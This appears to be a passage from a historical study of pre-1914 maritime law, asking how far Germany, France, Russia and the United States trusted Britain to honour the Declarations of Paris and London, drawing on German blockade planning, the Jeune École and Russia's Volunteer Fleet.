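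The American delegates approached contraband mainly as neutral exporters. They welcomed the list of goods that no belligerent could declare contraband, especially its inclusion of cotton. They also expected the free passage of food, coal and oil to neutral ports to greatly help American trade whenever the United States was neutral. In return they had given up the right to stop such goods on their way to an enemy through a neutral port, a right they described to Washington as "now regarded as of little value".

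The American delegates also obtained a joint recommendation on the International Prize Court. The American constitution made it difficult to let a foreign court hear appeals from American courts, so the conference suggested that states with this problem could have the court examine each case afresh and award compensation. But Root had told his delegates not to commit the United States to the court at all, which meant the country could help write the rules without promising to accept the court that would enforce them.

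France played a large part in the drafting. It lent Britain a jurist, Henri Fromageot, to help prepare the articles for discussion. Another French jurist, Louis Renault, chaired the main committees and wrote the report that foreign courts would use to interpret the text. The formula that settled the blockade dispute came from a recent French definition of the area in which warships could seize blockade-runners.

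France did not get everything it wanted at London. Like other continental powers, it held that a cargo was enemy property if its owner was an enemy national, while Britain, the United States and Japan went by where the owner lived and did business. The ten delegations split evenly and left the question open. French cooperation at London is better evidence of good relations with Britain than of confidence in how Britain would behave in a war between them.

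Germany's most valuable gain was the rule that food and other conditional contraband could pass freely through neutral ports such as Rotterdam. The powers that rejected the doctrine of continuous voyage had at first demanded that the others abandon it completely, for weapons as well as food. They pressed so hard that the British delegates feared the conference would collapse, but they eventually settled for ending the doctrine for conditional contraband alone. The British report does not say whether Germany led this fight. But it defended the concession by citing the case of a continental enemy that could draw freely on supplies from neutral neighbours, a description that fits Germany well.

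Russia had a stake in two other disputes because of its conduct in the war with Japan in 1904–05. It had sunk neutral British merchant ships, and some of its vessels had passed through the Suez Canal as merchantmen before becoming cruisers. At London, the powers that claimed a right to sink neutral prizes had to accept that they could use it only in emergencies. If the captor could not prove the emergency in court, his government would have to pay full compensation. The delegates who had defended the right most firmly said the new rules amounted to giving it up in all but a few cases, and the British admitted that this was their aim.

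The other dispute was over converting merchant ships into warships on the high seas. Britain was prepared to recognise a right to do this in return for safeguards against abuse, but the right's supporters refused any limit, and the Declaration left the matter out. This refusal matters for trust because a weaker navy could convert fast merchant ships into raiders after war had begun, much as it could once have licensed privateers. The states that insisted on this freedom kept a means of attacking British trade while signing rules meant to protect their own.

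The governments also disagreed about the form of the agreement. Grey wanted a declaration that the rules were already law, so that the prize court would apply them to everyone. He feared that without one, foreign judges might introduce new principles that would "unduly fetter" British warships. Some other governments preferred a reciprocal code, which would bind the parties only in wars between themselves and only as long as each side observed it. The ten powers eventually signed a single treaty, which opened with a statement that its rules matched generally recognised principles in substance.

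Rivals also heard, and could later read, how little Britain valued some of the rights it gave up. At the conference, its delegates opposed protecting even weapons shipped through neutral ports, because a "hard-pressed belligerent" would almost certainly disregard such a rule. They thought this argument weaker for food and coal, because the destination of such goods was easy to hide and the right to stop them would therefore not help much against a continental enemy. A German who followed this reasoning could ask what Britain would do if it found a way to stop the food or became desperate enough to try.

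Grey was just as frank in his instructions, which told his delegates to keep intact the belligerent rights that had proved essential to British sea power. The government published the instructions and the delegates' report in a 1909 parliamentary paper, which foreign governments could read. The report may have played down the concessions, because it was partly meant to persuade Parliament to accept the Declaration.

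The Americans judged Britain more kindly on one point. In London, Britain dropped its traditional claim to the right to search neutral merchant ships escorted by their own country's warships, and the American delegates credited this to "a spirit of conciliation". Grey, however, had written in his instructions that the claim had practically lost its importance and that Britain had not tried to enforce it since 1854. Britain therefore earned some goodwill from a rival by conceding almost nothing.

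### After the Lords' vote

Foreign governments had known since early 1908 that Parliament might not pass the legislation for the prize court. When Grey invited them to London, he said that his government would find it difficult, if not impossible, to pass it unless the powers first agreed on clearer rules. They did agree on clearer rules, but the Lords still rejected the Naval Prize Bill in December 1911.

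Four months later, Root gave an address on the Declaration as president of the American Society of International Law. He still called the wide agreement on a prize court an event of the first importance for peace. He was sympathetic to Britain's original hesitation over the court, which he attributed to its island position, its imported food and its dependence on its navy for survival. He was most concerned that quarrels over seized ships could draw neutrals into a war, as they had the United States in 1812.

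Root had an interest in defending a project to which he had sent delegates, and he was thinking mostly of wars in which his country would be neutral. Officials in Berlin had more reason to dwell on the arguments of the bill's opponents, who wanted Britain to keep its means of attacking trade for a major war, in which Germany was by then the most likely enemy.

### What a signature proves

All four rivals signed the Declaration of London, but this does not necessarily mean they trusted Britain, since a rule can be useful to a state that expects its enemy to break it. Keefer (2011), in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, argues that international law before 1914 set expectations and made violations more politically damaging, although it could not guarantee compliance. If Britain seized food on its way to Rotterdam, Germany could show the United States a rule that Britain had signed, which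 would have been useful even if nobody in Berlin expected the rule to restrain Britain.

Britain's rivals had real influence over the text negotiated in London. *Zwischen Normierung und Rüstungswettlauf* (2014), a German study of the law of naval war from 1856 to 1914, rejects the common claim that Britain alone determined that law in the nineteenth century. The rivals' hard bargaining suggests that they saw some value in the rules, since they would hardly have risked the collapse of the conference over continuous voyage otherwise. But the same rule would also protect their merchants in wars in which they were neutral, so we cannot infer from their persistence how they expected Britain to behave in a war against them.

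A government also needs much less confidence in a rule to sign it than to rely on it for protection. Suppose again that a war with the stronger power is coming, and that a rule would save the weaker state 100 in trade if the stronger power kept it. The weaker state has few cruisers, so it would give up only 5 in captures by obeying the rule. Even if a broken rule is worth nothing to the weaker state, it gains by signing as long as it thinks the stronger power's chance of complying is above 5%. In the earlier example, a rival had to be more than 70% confident before it made sense to do without a fleet. A government whose confidence was between 5% and 70% would therefore both sign the treaty and build the ships.

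## What German planners privately expected

At the London conference, Germany had won free passage for food through Rotterdam, but the officials who prepared the German economy for war expected Britain to stop that food anyway. *Trade in War*, by the political scientist Mariya Grinberg, traces their work and provides the strongest evidence that a rival government discounted Britain's promises.

These officials expected the Royal Navy to blockade German ports and seize German goods on neutral ships. They also thought it would confiscate neutral grain bound for a neutral port in a neutral ship, merely because the grain might end up in Germany. Germans often said the coming war would have three fronts: France, Russia and a British blockade.

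### Preparing for isolation

In November 1912, while European governments feared that the First Balkan War would spread, military representatives told Germany's Economic Mobilization Committee to plan for the most unfavourable conditions. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy would fight Britain, France and Russia, and the enemy would blockade the North Sea and the entrance to the Baltic. Only a passage across the Baltic to Denmark and Sweden would stay open. All later economic planning started from this scenario.

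Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was just as gloomy in an assessment of February 1914. About three-quarters of Germany's imports came by sea, and Moltke pointed out that most of these passed through the Strait of Gibraltar and the English Channel, which Britain could easily close to traffic bound for Germany. Officials did not expect much from the land routes either. Austria-Hungary would need whatever its neutral neighbours could spare, Italy and Switzerland would lose their supplies through the Mediterranean, and other neutrals would look after themselves.

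Germany would therefore have to live on what it had. A finance ministry report argued that if the enemy cut off foreign trade, money and weapons alone would achieve nothing, and only stockpiles could counter the blockade. Officials put the army's needs first, civilian food second and industry third. Most industries reported that their raw materials would last about three weeks, although textile firms had enough wool for three or four months.

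German officials planned to ban exports of food, weapons, medicines and important raw materials as soon as Germany mobilised. They also planned to slaughter more livestock, which would provide meat and leave more grain for people. They considered cutting tariffs on imported food but largely dismissed the idea, because they did not believe Britain would let any state, even a neutral one, bring anything into German ports.

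These preparations were far from adequate for the danger the officials described. The Reich Finance Administration rejected a proposal to buy large stocks during a political crisis because it thought the plan impractical. But German leaders expected to win within three or four months, so they could hope the war would end before the shortages became serious.

German planners made one exception to their forecast of isolation. They thought the United States was strong enough to defend its neutral rights against Britain, so they hoped to import American grain through the Netherlands, or through Sweden if the Dutch entered the war. They did not rely on these imports to feed the population, because most Dutch trade travelled in British ships and there were too few Dutch and American ships to replace them. Britain and France might also claim first refusal on food in American ships.

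### Forecast or precaution

Several details suggest that German officials expected Britain to break the rules and were not just preparing for the worst, although the military representatives had explicitly asked the committee to assume unfavourable conditions.

German planners expected Germany's world trade to continue in a war against France and Russia alone. A purely cautious planner would have assumed the worst of those enemies too, and would not have made an exception for American ships. The finance officials had an obvious reason to call the danger exaggerated, since they would have had to pay for the stocks, but the objection Grinberg reports concerned feasibility.

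The committee wanted grain statistics and export bans, so it lacked naval officers' motive to exaggerate the British threat. The finding also fits poorly with Grinberg's own theory, so she is less likely to have read it into the documents. She would have expected German planners to count on neutral trade, because Britain had respected neutral rights in its previous wars and the United States was well known for defending them. However, Britain had seized several German steamers during the Boer War.

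Grinberg concludes that Germany expected only Britain to disregard neutral rights. This may reflect Britain's position rather than a German belief that British ministers were less honest than French or Russian ones. In a war against France and Russia alone, Britain would be the major neutral power, with merchants who wanted to trade with Germany and a navy that could protect them. In a war against Britain, only the United States would be strong enough to take over that role. German officials thought that even if Britain stayed neutral, grain imports would depend on the position France and Russia took on contraband.

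The evidence therefore fits two of the hypotheses better than the others. German officials put almost no trust in Britain's signature, but they still expected neutral rights to be respected when a powerful neutral had an interest in enforcing them. They gave Dutch and Swedish neutrality little weight by itself.

### Which promise the planners doubted

By November 1912 the House of Lords had rejected the Naval Prize Bill, and no state had ratified the Declaration of London. A German official therefore had reason to plan without the declaration even if he did not especially distrust Britain. The Dutch would have benefited greatly from it and were not planning to fight Britain, but they were also unsure whether it would be valid in wartime. *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, attributes their doubt to the failure to ratify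 the declaration.

The Declaration of Paris, by contrast, was in force among all the main European powers. We can judge how far German distrust extended by identifying which of the expected British measures would have broken the Declaration.

| Expected British measure | Declaration of Paris, in force | Declaration of London, unratified |
|---|---|---|
| Capture German merchant ships | Lawful | Lawful |
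| Close Hamburg to all shipping | Lawful if enough warships cut off access | Lawful on the same condition |
| Take American grain from a Dutch ship bound for Rotterdam | Open to argument: Britain could call the grain contraband and claim that it was going on to the German army | Unlawful |
| Take German exports from a Dutch ship leaving Rotterdam | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The planners worried most about grain, which only the unratified rules clearly protected on its way to Rotterdam. Much of the German pessimism about food was therefore compatible with believing that Britain would keep its binding promises.

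German expectations about exports are harder to reconcile with that belief. According to Grinberg, German officials expected exports to stop because Britain would violate neutral rights. Goods leaving Germany could not be contraband, so the neutral-flag rule of 1856 protected them on a Dutch ship from Rotterdam. If the officials had this route in mind, they expected Britain to break the older and firmer treaty of 1856 too.

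German planners may not have distinguished carefully between the two treaties. Grinberg measures their expectations against the London rules, which she describes as the basis of the dominant legal standard at the time. The assessments of November 1912 and February 1914 came after the Lords' vote, so they cannot show whether the vote created the distrust or only confirmed it.

German officials also considered having German merchant ships trade under the American flag. They rejected the idea partly because they understood the London rules to require a ship to change its flag at least sixty days before war broke out, and nobody could predict the date. They also doubted that Britain would respect a change made in time, and they expected the Royal Navy to destroy the ships. They were thus prepared to follow an unratified rule that they did not expect to protect them from Britain, though this required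 little sacrifice because they expected the scheme to fail anyway.

### German plans that seemed to rely on the law

In 1909 Germany gave its navy prize rules modelled on the Declaration of London. Its courts still used the Declaration's categories during the war. According to *Prize law during the world war*, many German decisions depended on whether the Declaration classed an article as absolute or conditional contraband, a distinction that British Orders in Council had largely abandoned.

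These rules governed what German captains could seize from other countries' ships and did not protect German cargoes. The German navy had few cruisers, so Germany gave up as little by adopting the rules as it had by signing the Declaration. Their adoption therefore does not show that anyone in Berlin expected Britain to comply.

Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands is better evidence, because it affected the main campaign plan. According to German History in Documents and Images, the 1905 plan of his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, would have sent the German army through both Belgium and the Netherlands to defeat France. Moltke dropped the march through the Netherlands. 1914-1918-online links this change partly to a growing fear of a British blockade and says that he wanted to keep the country as a "windpipe" for Germany.

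Historians usually date Moltke's description of the neutral Netherlands as Germany's windpipe to a memorandum of 1911. He also explained his decision not to invade the country in notes that van Voorst tot Voorst, in *Schlieffen's operatieplan van 1905*, dates to November 1914 and the summer of 1915. By then the war had shown how useful Dutch neutrality was, so these notes are weaker evidence of what he thought before the war. He had a military reason too, because a study of 1907–08 had concluded that Dutch resistance could delay the German advance at a critical time.

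Moltke chose to preserve the Netherlands as a trade outlet even though, as War on the Rocks notes, marching through it would have been more convenient for the army. He would hardly have accepted a harder route if he had been certain that nothing could reach Germany through Rotterdam. But the outlet was worth keeping even if it had only a modest chance of working, and the economic planners thought that chance depended on American ships. Moltke's decision shows that he saw some prospect of trade through a neutral country, but not that he trusted Britain to allow it.

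German naval officers prepared to fight a British fleet that came to blockade the German coast. On their own, these plans could suggest trust in British restraint. Most lawyers thought that an effective blockade required ships near the coast, so the Germans could have been counting on Britain to obey the Declaration of Paris.

But the British navy had military reasons to stay close to German ports, regardless of the law. Before aircraft and radar, the only way to know whether the German fleet had left port was to watch the port. The Germans could therefore have predicted a close blockade without considering the Declaration of Paris. Their economic planners, meanwhile, expected Britain to interfere with trade as far away as the Channel and Gibraltar.

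### Caprivi and Tirpitz

German strategists had once given the law a much larger role, according to the historian Rolf Hobson in *Maritimer Imperialismus*, a book on German naval strategy reviewed at length in Connections. Hobson's main example is Leo von Caprivi, who headed the German Admiralty from 1883 to 1888 and later became chancellor.

Caprivi planned for a long war against France and Russia, in which Germany would need food and raw materials from overseas. The fleet's main task was to prevent a blockade of the German coast. In Hobson's account, German planners recognised that maritime law and the interests of neutrals, Britain above all, would sharply limit a French and Russian campaign against German trade.

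This gave a fairly small navy considerable leverage. If it could keep enemy warships away from the coast, the enemy could not maintain an effective blockade. Neutral ships could then lawfully carry everything except contraband into German ports, and the French would risk a quarrel with Britain by stopping them.

Hobson's earlier work, *The German School of Naval Thought* (1996), describes a more pessimistic Caprivi. He thought France could easily close off the North Sea, since the British Isles stood between Germany and the Atlantic, and that Germany could not break a blockade so far from its coast. He hoped only that fast merchant steamers could outrun the French cruisers and reach waters the German navy controlled. He evidently did not expect the law and the neutrals to solve the whole problem of a blockade.

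Alfred von Tirpitz, who led Germany's naval expansion from 1897, built his fleet with Britain in mind. According to Hobson, he and his followers assumed that a German battle fleet smaller than Britain's could force the British to fight and prevent a successful blockade, without help from maritime law or the neutrals' common interest in resisting the strongest sea power. Hobson considers this irrational and Caprivi's approach realistic.

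The reviewer in Connections praises Hobson's book but thinks it unhelpful to call Tirpitz misguided for failing to count on the neutrals. The objection is fair, because Hobson's criticism depends on neutrals being willing and able to restrain Britain in a great war, and Tirpitz had reason to doubt that. The reviewer also thinks Hobson exaggerates the break between planning against France and Russia and the later fleet against Britain. Tirpitz and another naval strategist, Curt von Maltzahn, saw continuity between the two.

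Tirpitz's approach is also weak evidence of distrust because he held his views long before Britain became Germany's likely opponent, so they can't have come from disappointment with British promises. Hobson shows that Tirpitz was writing in 1877 that the only goal of battle on the open sea was to annihilate the enemy. In 1891 he wanted everything the navy did to prepare it for a decisive battle. Hobson traces these views to officers who borrowed their theory from land warfare and resented the navy's small role in the nation's wars. A navy that wanted battleships had little reason to ask how much a treaty could protect it.

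Caprivi needed Britain to stay neutral and defend its own trade. Britain had strong reasons to do both, so his plans did not depend on trust in British self-restraint. The change from Caprivi to Tirpitz is therefore better evidence of whom Germany expected to fight than of whether it had stopped believing British promises.

Tirpitz took an interest in what the law would let Germany do. Before the Hague conference of 1907, the British Admiralty believed that the right to seize contraband could hurt Britain even when Britain was at war, because enemy cruisers could seize food and materials carried in neutral ships. Matthew Seligmann, a historian of the British navy, notes in *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?* that Tirpitz's office took the same view in a memorandum of April 1907.

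### Whether they judged Britain correctly

The first weeks of the war showed that the planners had been too pessimistic. On 30 August 1914 the German chancellor wrote that buying raw materials from neutral countries "does not seem impossible", especially through the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden. According to Grinberg, German merchants were surprised that they could still import wool from British colonies. British coal and coke reached Germany through Stockholm, and Britain did not ban their export to the enemy until May 1915.

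Food was harder to import. Rice, maize and meat came in fairly freely, but Britain confiscated much of the American grain that German buyers had shipped to the Netherlands. The planners had thought American grain was the one cargo that might get through, so they overestimated how much the United States would protect it.

Britain justified such seizures in its orders of August and October 1914. According to *Nelson's history of the war*, Britain and France rejected the London lists of contraband and free goods and extended the doctrine of continuous voyage to conditional contraband in some cases, such as when the ship's papers named no consignee or one in enemy territory. This would have broken the promise about Rotterdam if the London rules had been in force.

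Historians disagree about whether Britain intended to do this all along. Avner Offer, in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), uses belligerent remarks by Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, its professional head, to argue that the Admiralty never meant to let the law restrain it. If he is right, the German officials judged their opponents correctly.

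Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain planned to use its dominance in banking, insurance, shipping and cable communications to cause a global economic collapse that would quickly deprive Germany of the money to fight. Several historians reject this. But even if Lambert is right, Britain could have used much of this power without breaking either Declaration, since neither required British firms to insure or carry neutral cargo. German officials had seen part of this danger when they noted how much Dutch trade travelled in British ships.

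Seligmann thinks the navy's own plans are enough to explain Britain's position at London, without assuming that Britain secretly intended to cheat. Until 1912 the Admiralty meant to station destroyers off the German coast, with cruisers supporting them from behind. Their main purpose was to watch the German fleet, but they could also maintain a lawful blockade. Fleet orders of 1911 said there was "very little doubt" that the military blockade would also work as a commercial one. Other warships could then catch blockade-runners as far away as the Straits of Dover.

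A navy with these plans would want broad blockade rights and could do without rights over contraband, which is roughly what Britain asked for in London. Seligmann adds that the Cabinet, not the Admiralty, decided high policy, so a few fierce remarks by naval leaders do not prove that the government planned to break its word. The government was still trying to bring the London rules into British law in July 1914.

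The Admiralty changed its plans in May 1912. Its new leaders feared that submarines, mines and stronger coastal defences would make it too dangerous to keep destroyers near Germany. Distance was also a problem, because crews needed rest and ships needed fuel, so no more than a third of the destroyers could have been on station at any time. The Admiralty moved its watching forces back to the middle of the North Sea, where they could no longer maintain a legal blockade. It could then put pressure on the German economy only by capturing German merchant ships and seizing contraband from neutral ones.

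Britain now depended on a right it had spent years trying to restrict. The German committee that assumed a complete stoppage of trade met six months later. Its members probably knew nothing about the British decision that had made their forecast more plausible.

Seligmann thinks that from 1908 to 1913 British planners mainly hoped to provoke the German fleet into coming out to fight by attacking German trade, rather than to starve Germany into surrender. Several doubted that they could cut Germany off. Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson thought that a blockade of the German North Sea ports would be "almost useless" if Holland stayed neutral. Edmond Slade, the Director of Naval Intelligence from 1907 to 1909, said it would be practically impossible to prove that a cargo for a Dutch or Belgian port was really bound for Germany. Some British admirals were thus more confident than Germany's own economic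 planners that trade through neutral Holland would keep Germany supplied, as Moltke hoped.

The British government was also divided over how to handle trade with Germany in a war. In *Trade in War*, Grinberg describes a committee that met from 1911 to consider trade with the enemy. The Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, assumed that every belligerent would respect neutral rights, so it saw little point in banning British exports to Germany when neutral merchants could take over the business. The Admiralty wanted to deny Germany food and raw materials from every source, including neutrals.

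Lord Esher, a courtier and influential defence adviser, predicted that the British public would demand maximum pressure on Germany from the start of a war, so loudly that no government could resist. He was talking about British trade with the enemy, but a public in that mood was unlikely to defend neutral trade with Germany either.

Two other historians emphasise the limits on what a British government could do. Isabel Hull defends the role of law in relations between states in *A Scrap of Paper*, and according to Seligmann she discusses the importance of the prize courts' independence from the government. Independent judges could refuse to condemn a cargo if the navy had no evidence against it, so ministers could not simply order the result they wanted. But the judges had to take account of Orders in Council, and the government could change what the captor had to prove by issuing new ones.

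In *Great Britain, international law, and the evolution of maritime strategic thought, 1856-1914*, Frei argues that maritime law and naval strategy were both based on long-term state interests, and that Britain used the law to protect its own. On this view, Britain could sincerely support the rules for as long as they suited it.

Seligmann's case that Britain planned no deception is persuasive, particularly since the Admiralty had to improvise so much after 1914. But German officials had to predict what Britain would do in a long war, and they could not infer that from its sincerity in 1909. Even British officials disagreed about it. In 1911 Maurice Hankey, the assistant secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, saw that Britain would probably want a longer contraband list in wartime. His superior, Sir Charles Ottley, dismissed the idea as too "violent a volte-face" and did not believe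 that Britain could defy all the neutrals at once, but the war proved Hankey right.

Ottley was right that the neutrals would object. On 17 August 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, ordered great care with neutral ships because it was of "prime importance" to keep the United States friendly. The German officials had therefore correctly identified the neutral that Britain feared most. American displeasure slowed Britain but did not stop it. In March 1915 Britain issued an order that aimed to stop all goods that were going to Germany, came from Germany or belonged to Germans, including the German exports that the Paris rules protected in neutral ships.

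Britain justified this order as a reprisal for illegal German acts. A later British assessment, which Seligmann quotes, conceded that the order would have been difficult to justify without those acts. The German planners had therefore predicted what Britain would do but not how soon, and Germany's own conduct helped bring it about.

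## What French, Russian and American naval planners assumed

German officials were trying to work out how their country could survive a British blockade, whereas the best-known French and Russian schemes were to attack Britain's trade, which was larger and more exposed than theirs. For generations the American government had asked for rules that protected merchant ships, but by 1900 some of its naval officers thought those rules no longer suited a country with a growing navy and few merchant ships on the oceans.

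Plans to attack Britain are difficult to use as evidence of whether planners trusted it, because an officer who meant to burn British merchant ships might still have expected the Royal Navy to spare neutral ones. For each country, we therefore have to ask separately whether planners expected Britain to keep its word, whether they meant to keep their own, and whether the law affected their planning at all.

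### The Jeune École

French officers were thinking about how to beat Britain by attacking its trade long before the Declaration of Paris. The naval journal Études marines (2025) reprints an 1832 essay in which the officer Jean Grivel argued that France could not win by fighting fleet against fleet. France had about 74 ships of the line and frigates. Britain would have at least as many in the first year of a war, and could double or triple that number in the second. But Britain also had 25,000 merchant ships to protect, and France had few.

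Grivel wanted French warships to raid British shipping on a large scale and to sink or burn whatever they caught. The journal's editors explain that he expected the Royal Navy to watch the French ports, which would stop captors from bringing their prizes home. He thought that even if Britain lost few ships, it would have to sail them in convoy, and higher freight and insurance costs would put its merchants at a disadvantage in every market.

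A weak navy can raise the cost of trade it cannot stop, because insurance spreads the losses across all shipowners. If raiders sink one ship in fifty, insurers have to charge every owner about an extra 2% of the value of ship and cargo, so the 49 owners whose ships arrive safely pay as well.

Grivel wanted state warships, rather than privateers, to capture British merchant ships. He thought that privateers did well at the start of a war, but that once enemy patrols were in place, France lost the privateers and its best sailors with them. When France agreed to abolish privateering in 1856, it gave up a weapon that at least one of its strategists considered wasteful. The Declaration still allowed state warships to capture British merchant ships.

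His son Richild Grivel revived the idea in 1869, proposing to attack Britain's trade while still building battleships for use against weaker navies. According to Hobson, France had by then fought three intense arms races with Britain and found that clever technology could not make up for British money and industry. France's defeat by the German states in 1870–71 made the problem worse, because the army then had first claim on the budget.

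The Jeune École, or "young school", formed around Admiral Théophile Aube and the journalist Gabriel Charmes. Russia's use of small torpedo launches against the Ottoman navy in 1877–78 had impressed its members. They believed that swarms of cheap torpedo boats could keep British battleships in port while faster ships destroyed British trade. Hobson says they hoped soaring insurance rates would cause enough economic and social turmoil to force Britain out of the war, and did not expect to starve it.

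The Declaration of Paris hindered this plan, mainly because it protected British cargoes as well as French ones. If French raiders made British ships too expensive to insure, a Manchester merchant could send his cotton cloth in an American ship, and French cruisers would have to let it pass. British shipowners would lose business, but much of Britain's trade would continue.

| French measure | Position under the Declaration of Paris |
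|---|---|
| Warships capture British merchant ships | Lawful |
| Private owners raid under letters of marque | Banned, though the plan did not need them |
| A cruiser takes British cloth from an American ship | Unlawful |
| A cruiser burns a British ship with American cloth aboard | Hard to reconcile with the protection of neutral goods |
| Warships shell an undefended British port | Not covered |

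The school therefore had a strategic reason to hope that the law would collapse in a great war, and its leaders predicted that it would. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Talking Strategy (2023) with the Norwegian admiral and historian Arne Røksund, Aube and Charmes regarded treaties as "scraps of paper" that states would tear up when war began. The notes add that many other strategists in the decades before and after the First World War thought the same.

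Aube was most explicit about attacks on coastal towns. The profile *Vice-Admiral Hyacinthe Laurent Théophile Aube*, on the website GlobalSecurity, quotes an 1882 article in which he argued that striking at the enemy's wealth was "not only legitimate but obligatory". He expected fleets that controlled the sea to burn or ransom coastal cities, fortified or not. He wrote that navies had once done this and stopped, but would do it again, and that "Strasbourg and Peronne assure it".

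Strasbourg and Péronne were French towns that the German army had bombarded in 1870–71. Aube's main evidence that legal limits would fail was German conduct on land, so he did not need to accuse Britain of breaking any promise at sea. But he also thought France would be on the defensive in a future naval war. In a war with Britain, the British fleet would probably control the sea, so his forecast seems to have covered British attacks on French towns as well as French attacks on British ones.

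That is the closest Aube came in these passages to judging British good faith, and he based it on a general theory that any state fighting for high stakes would attack its enemy's wealth. Someone who held that view would have discounted a promise from Britain just as he would one from the Netherlands or Denmark.

The theory was also convenient for Aube. If he had expected all the belligerents to obey the Declaration, he would have had to explain how France could win a war on trade while British goods travelled safely under neutral flags. So we cannot tell from his published articles how much of his scepticism was a forecast and how much was a justification for what he wanted to do.

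British promises mattered less to France than to Germany. Jean Grivel pointed out in 1832 that France had little at sea for an enemy to take, and it could import goods by land from several neighbours. Even a French government that fully trusted Britain to observe the neutral-flag rule would have gained only modestly from it in a war with Britain.

The British government asked the French government whether it accepted responsibility for Aube's articles. The French government dissociated itself from them, but in 1886 it made him navy minister and began to build ships that suited his ideas. The GlobalSecurity profile reports that British observers then attached no serious value to the disavowal. They discounted a French assurance much as German officials later discounted British ones, and they had good reason, since France's later actions contradicted its words.

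As minister, Aube planned to base "groups of combat" in the French colonies to harass enemy trade. Each was to have a cruiser capable of twenty knots, two fast gunboats and eight torpedo boats. The scheme failed because the torpedo boats could not cope with rough seas. One capsized within sight of Toulon, another sank in a gale off Normandy in 1889 with all fourteen of her crew, and fifty recently built boats needed expensive repairs. Hobson thinks the school's strategy became workable only with the ocean-going submarine, thirty years later. French plans for a war on trade thus faced technical limits well before a war could test how far the law would have restrained France.

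### French critics, Fashoda and the Entente

The profile of Aube names only one opponent of his proposals, Admiral Bourgois, who objected in 1885. That probably understates the opposition. Hobson describes thirty years of furious debate in the French navy, although much of it concerned technology, budgets and domestic politics. Røksund's *The Jeune École* (2007) draws on unpublished papers in the French naval archives, so historians do not have to depend on Aube's articles alone. Its chapter on the school's ideas has separate sections on the school's critics and on its belief that international law was incompatible with war.

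French commanders had received very different orders before Aube became prominent. The French maritime organisation IFMER describes naval instructions, apparently from the war of 1870, that required officers to carry out their mission with "courtesy" and not to disturb neutral shipping or do anything to offend Britain. IFMER says the instructions matched the spirit of the Declaration of Paris.

These orders show that the French navy could plan to keep the rules. But the two motives behind them are hard to separate, since a French government fighting Prussia had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Britain, the strongest neutral at sea, whatever it thought of the treaty. French officers could not have applied the same reasoning to a war against Britain, when offending the British would no longer matter.

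French lawyers had more confidence in the rules themselves. Charles Dupuis, who taught at the École des sciences politiques in Paris, published a book on English doctrines of naval warfare in about 1899. Looking back on that book in *Le droit de la guerre*, Dupuis (1911) wrote that there had been no sign at the time of how much the Hague and London conferences would achieve between 1907 and 1909. He called the Declaration of Paris the first stage of that work. His pleasure at the progress is evidence of what a jurist valued when Britain was already France's friend, but it is a poor guide to what French admirals would have expected in a war against Britain.

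France and Britain last came close to war in 1898, when a small French expedition met a much larger British and Egyptian force at Fashoda on the upper Nile. France withdrew, partly because its navy was not ready to fight. Neutral rights played no visible part in that decision. The dispute was about territory, and the law of the sea could not help France hold a fort hundreds of miles inland.

Hobson says that the French navy eventually adopted, apparently around the time of the Fashoda crisis, the mixed strategy that Richild Grivel had proposed in 1869. France would raid British trade and keep a battle fleet for use against its continental rivals. Even if French planners relied on Britain's legal restraint, they did not rely on it enough to give up commerce raiding.

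The Entente of 1904 led French planners to think mainly about Germany. Belligerent rights that had once threatened French trade became useful to France, because Britain would probably use them against a common enemy. Crawford, a historian with the US Navy's history office, lists France among the states that had favoured the American proposal of 1856 for the immunity of private property. By 1907 France was voting with Britain against immunity.

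In 1912 France moved its Atlantic battleships to the Mediterranean, which left its northern coast largely dependent on British help in a war with Germany, though Britain had made no binding promise to help. French leaders took a much greater risk on Britain's goodwill than they had ever taken on the Declaration of Paris, because both governments now feared Germany. French hostility to Britain faded after 1904 because of colonial bargains and the growth of German power, so the change is weak evidence that maritime law reassured France.

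### Russia's Volunteer Fleet

Russia and Britain came close to war in 1878. Russia had defeated the Ottoman Empire and imposed a peace that would have greatly increased Russian influence in the Balkans, and Britain sent warships towards Constantinople. Russia had few cruisers to attack British trade, so supporters of the government raised money from the public to buy fast passenger steamers, starting with three from a Hamburg shipping line. In a war, the steamers would be armed and used to attack British merchant ships. The Congress of Berlin ended the crisis that summer, before any were used this way.

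Russia kept the organisation, known as the Volunteer Fleet. In peacetime its ships carried passengers and freight, particularly between the Black Sea and the Russian Far East. This gave Russia a reserve of potential cruisers that covered at least part of their own costs, which suited a government that could not afford to match the Royal Navy.

The Volunteer Fleet revived the threat that Britain had feared from American merchant ships in 1856, but this time the state would control the ships. Unlike a privateer, a Volunteer Fleet steamer would have a naval commander and serve under the Russian naval flag, so the Russian government could argue that she had become a warship and that the Declaration of Paris did not apply to her.

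The argument was reasonable, because the Declaration abolished privateering without defining it. The Hague conference of 1907 later adopted a similar test. As Crawford summarises the convention, a converted merchant ship had to be under the state's direct authority and responsibility, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and the state had to announce the conversion in its navy list. The powers still could not agree on where a ship might be converted. This mattered to Russia because treaties closed the Turkish Straits to warships but let merchant ships pass, so a steamer could leave the Black Sea with a cargo and be converted into a warship in open water.

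Russian planners seem to have taken the law into account. In 1878 they could have defied the Declaration openly by issuing letters of marque, but they chose a form they could defend as lawful. They may have done so out of respect for the treaty or to avoid trouble with neutrals, whose ports Russian cruisers would have needed for coal and repairs. Neutrals could close those ports to a privateer much more easily than to a warship.

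The plan also weakened the bargain that had produced the Declaration. If Lemnitzer is right about that bargain, Russia was still benefiting from Britain's concession on neutral ships while partly reviving the privateering that Britain had made the concession to end. Russian planners had to consider that Britain might call the Volunteer Fleet privateering and use that as grounds to disregard the rest of the Declaration, including its protection of neutral cargoes.

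None of this shows whether Russian officers expected Britain to keep its word. The Volunteer Fleet was meant to damage British trade, so it would have been just as useful whether or not Britain kept its promises. It could not have protected Russian trade or forced the Royal Navy to respect neutral ships.

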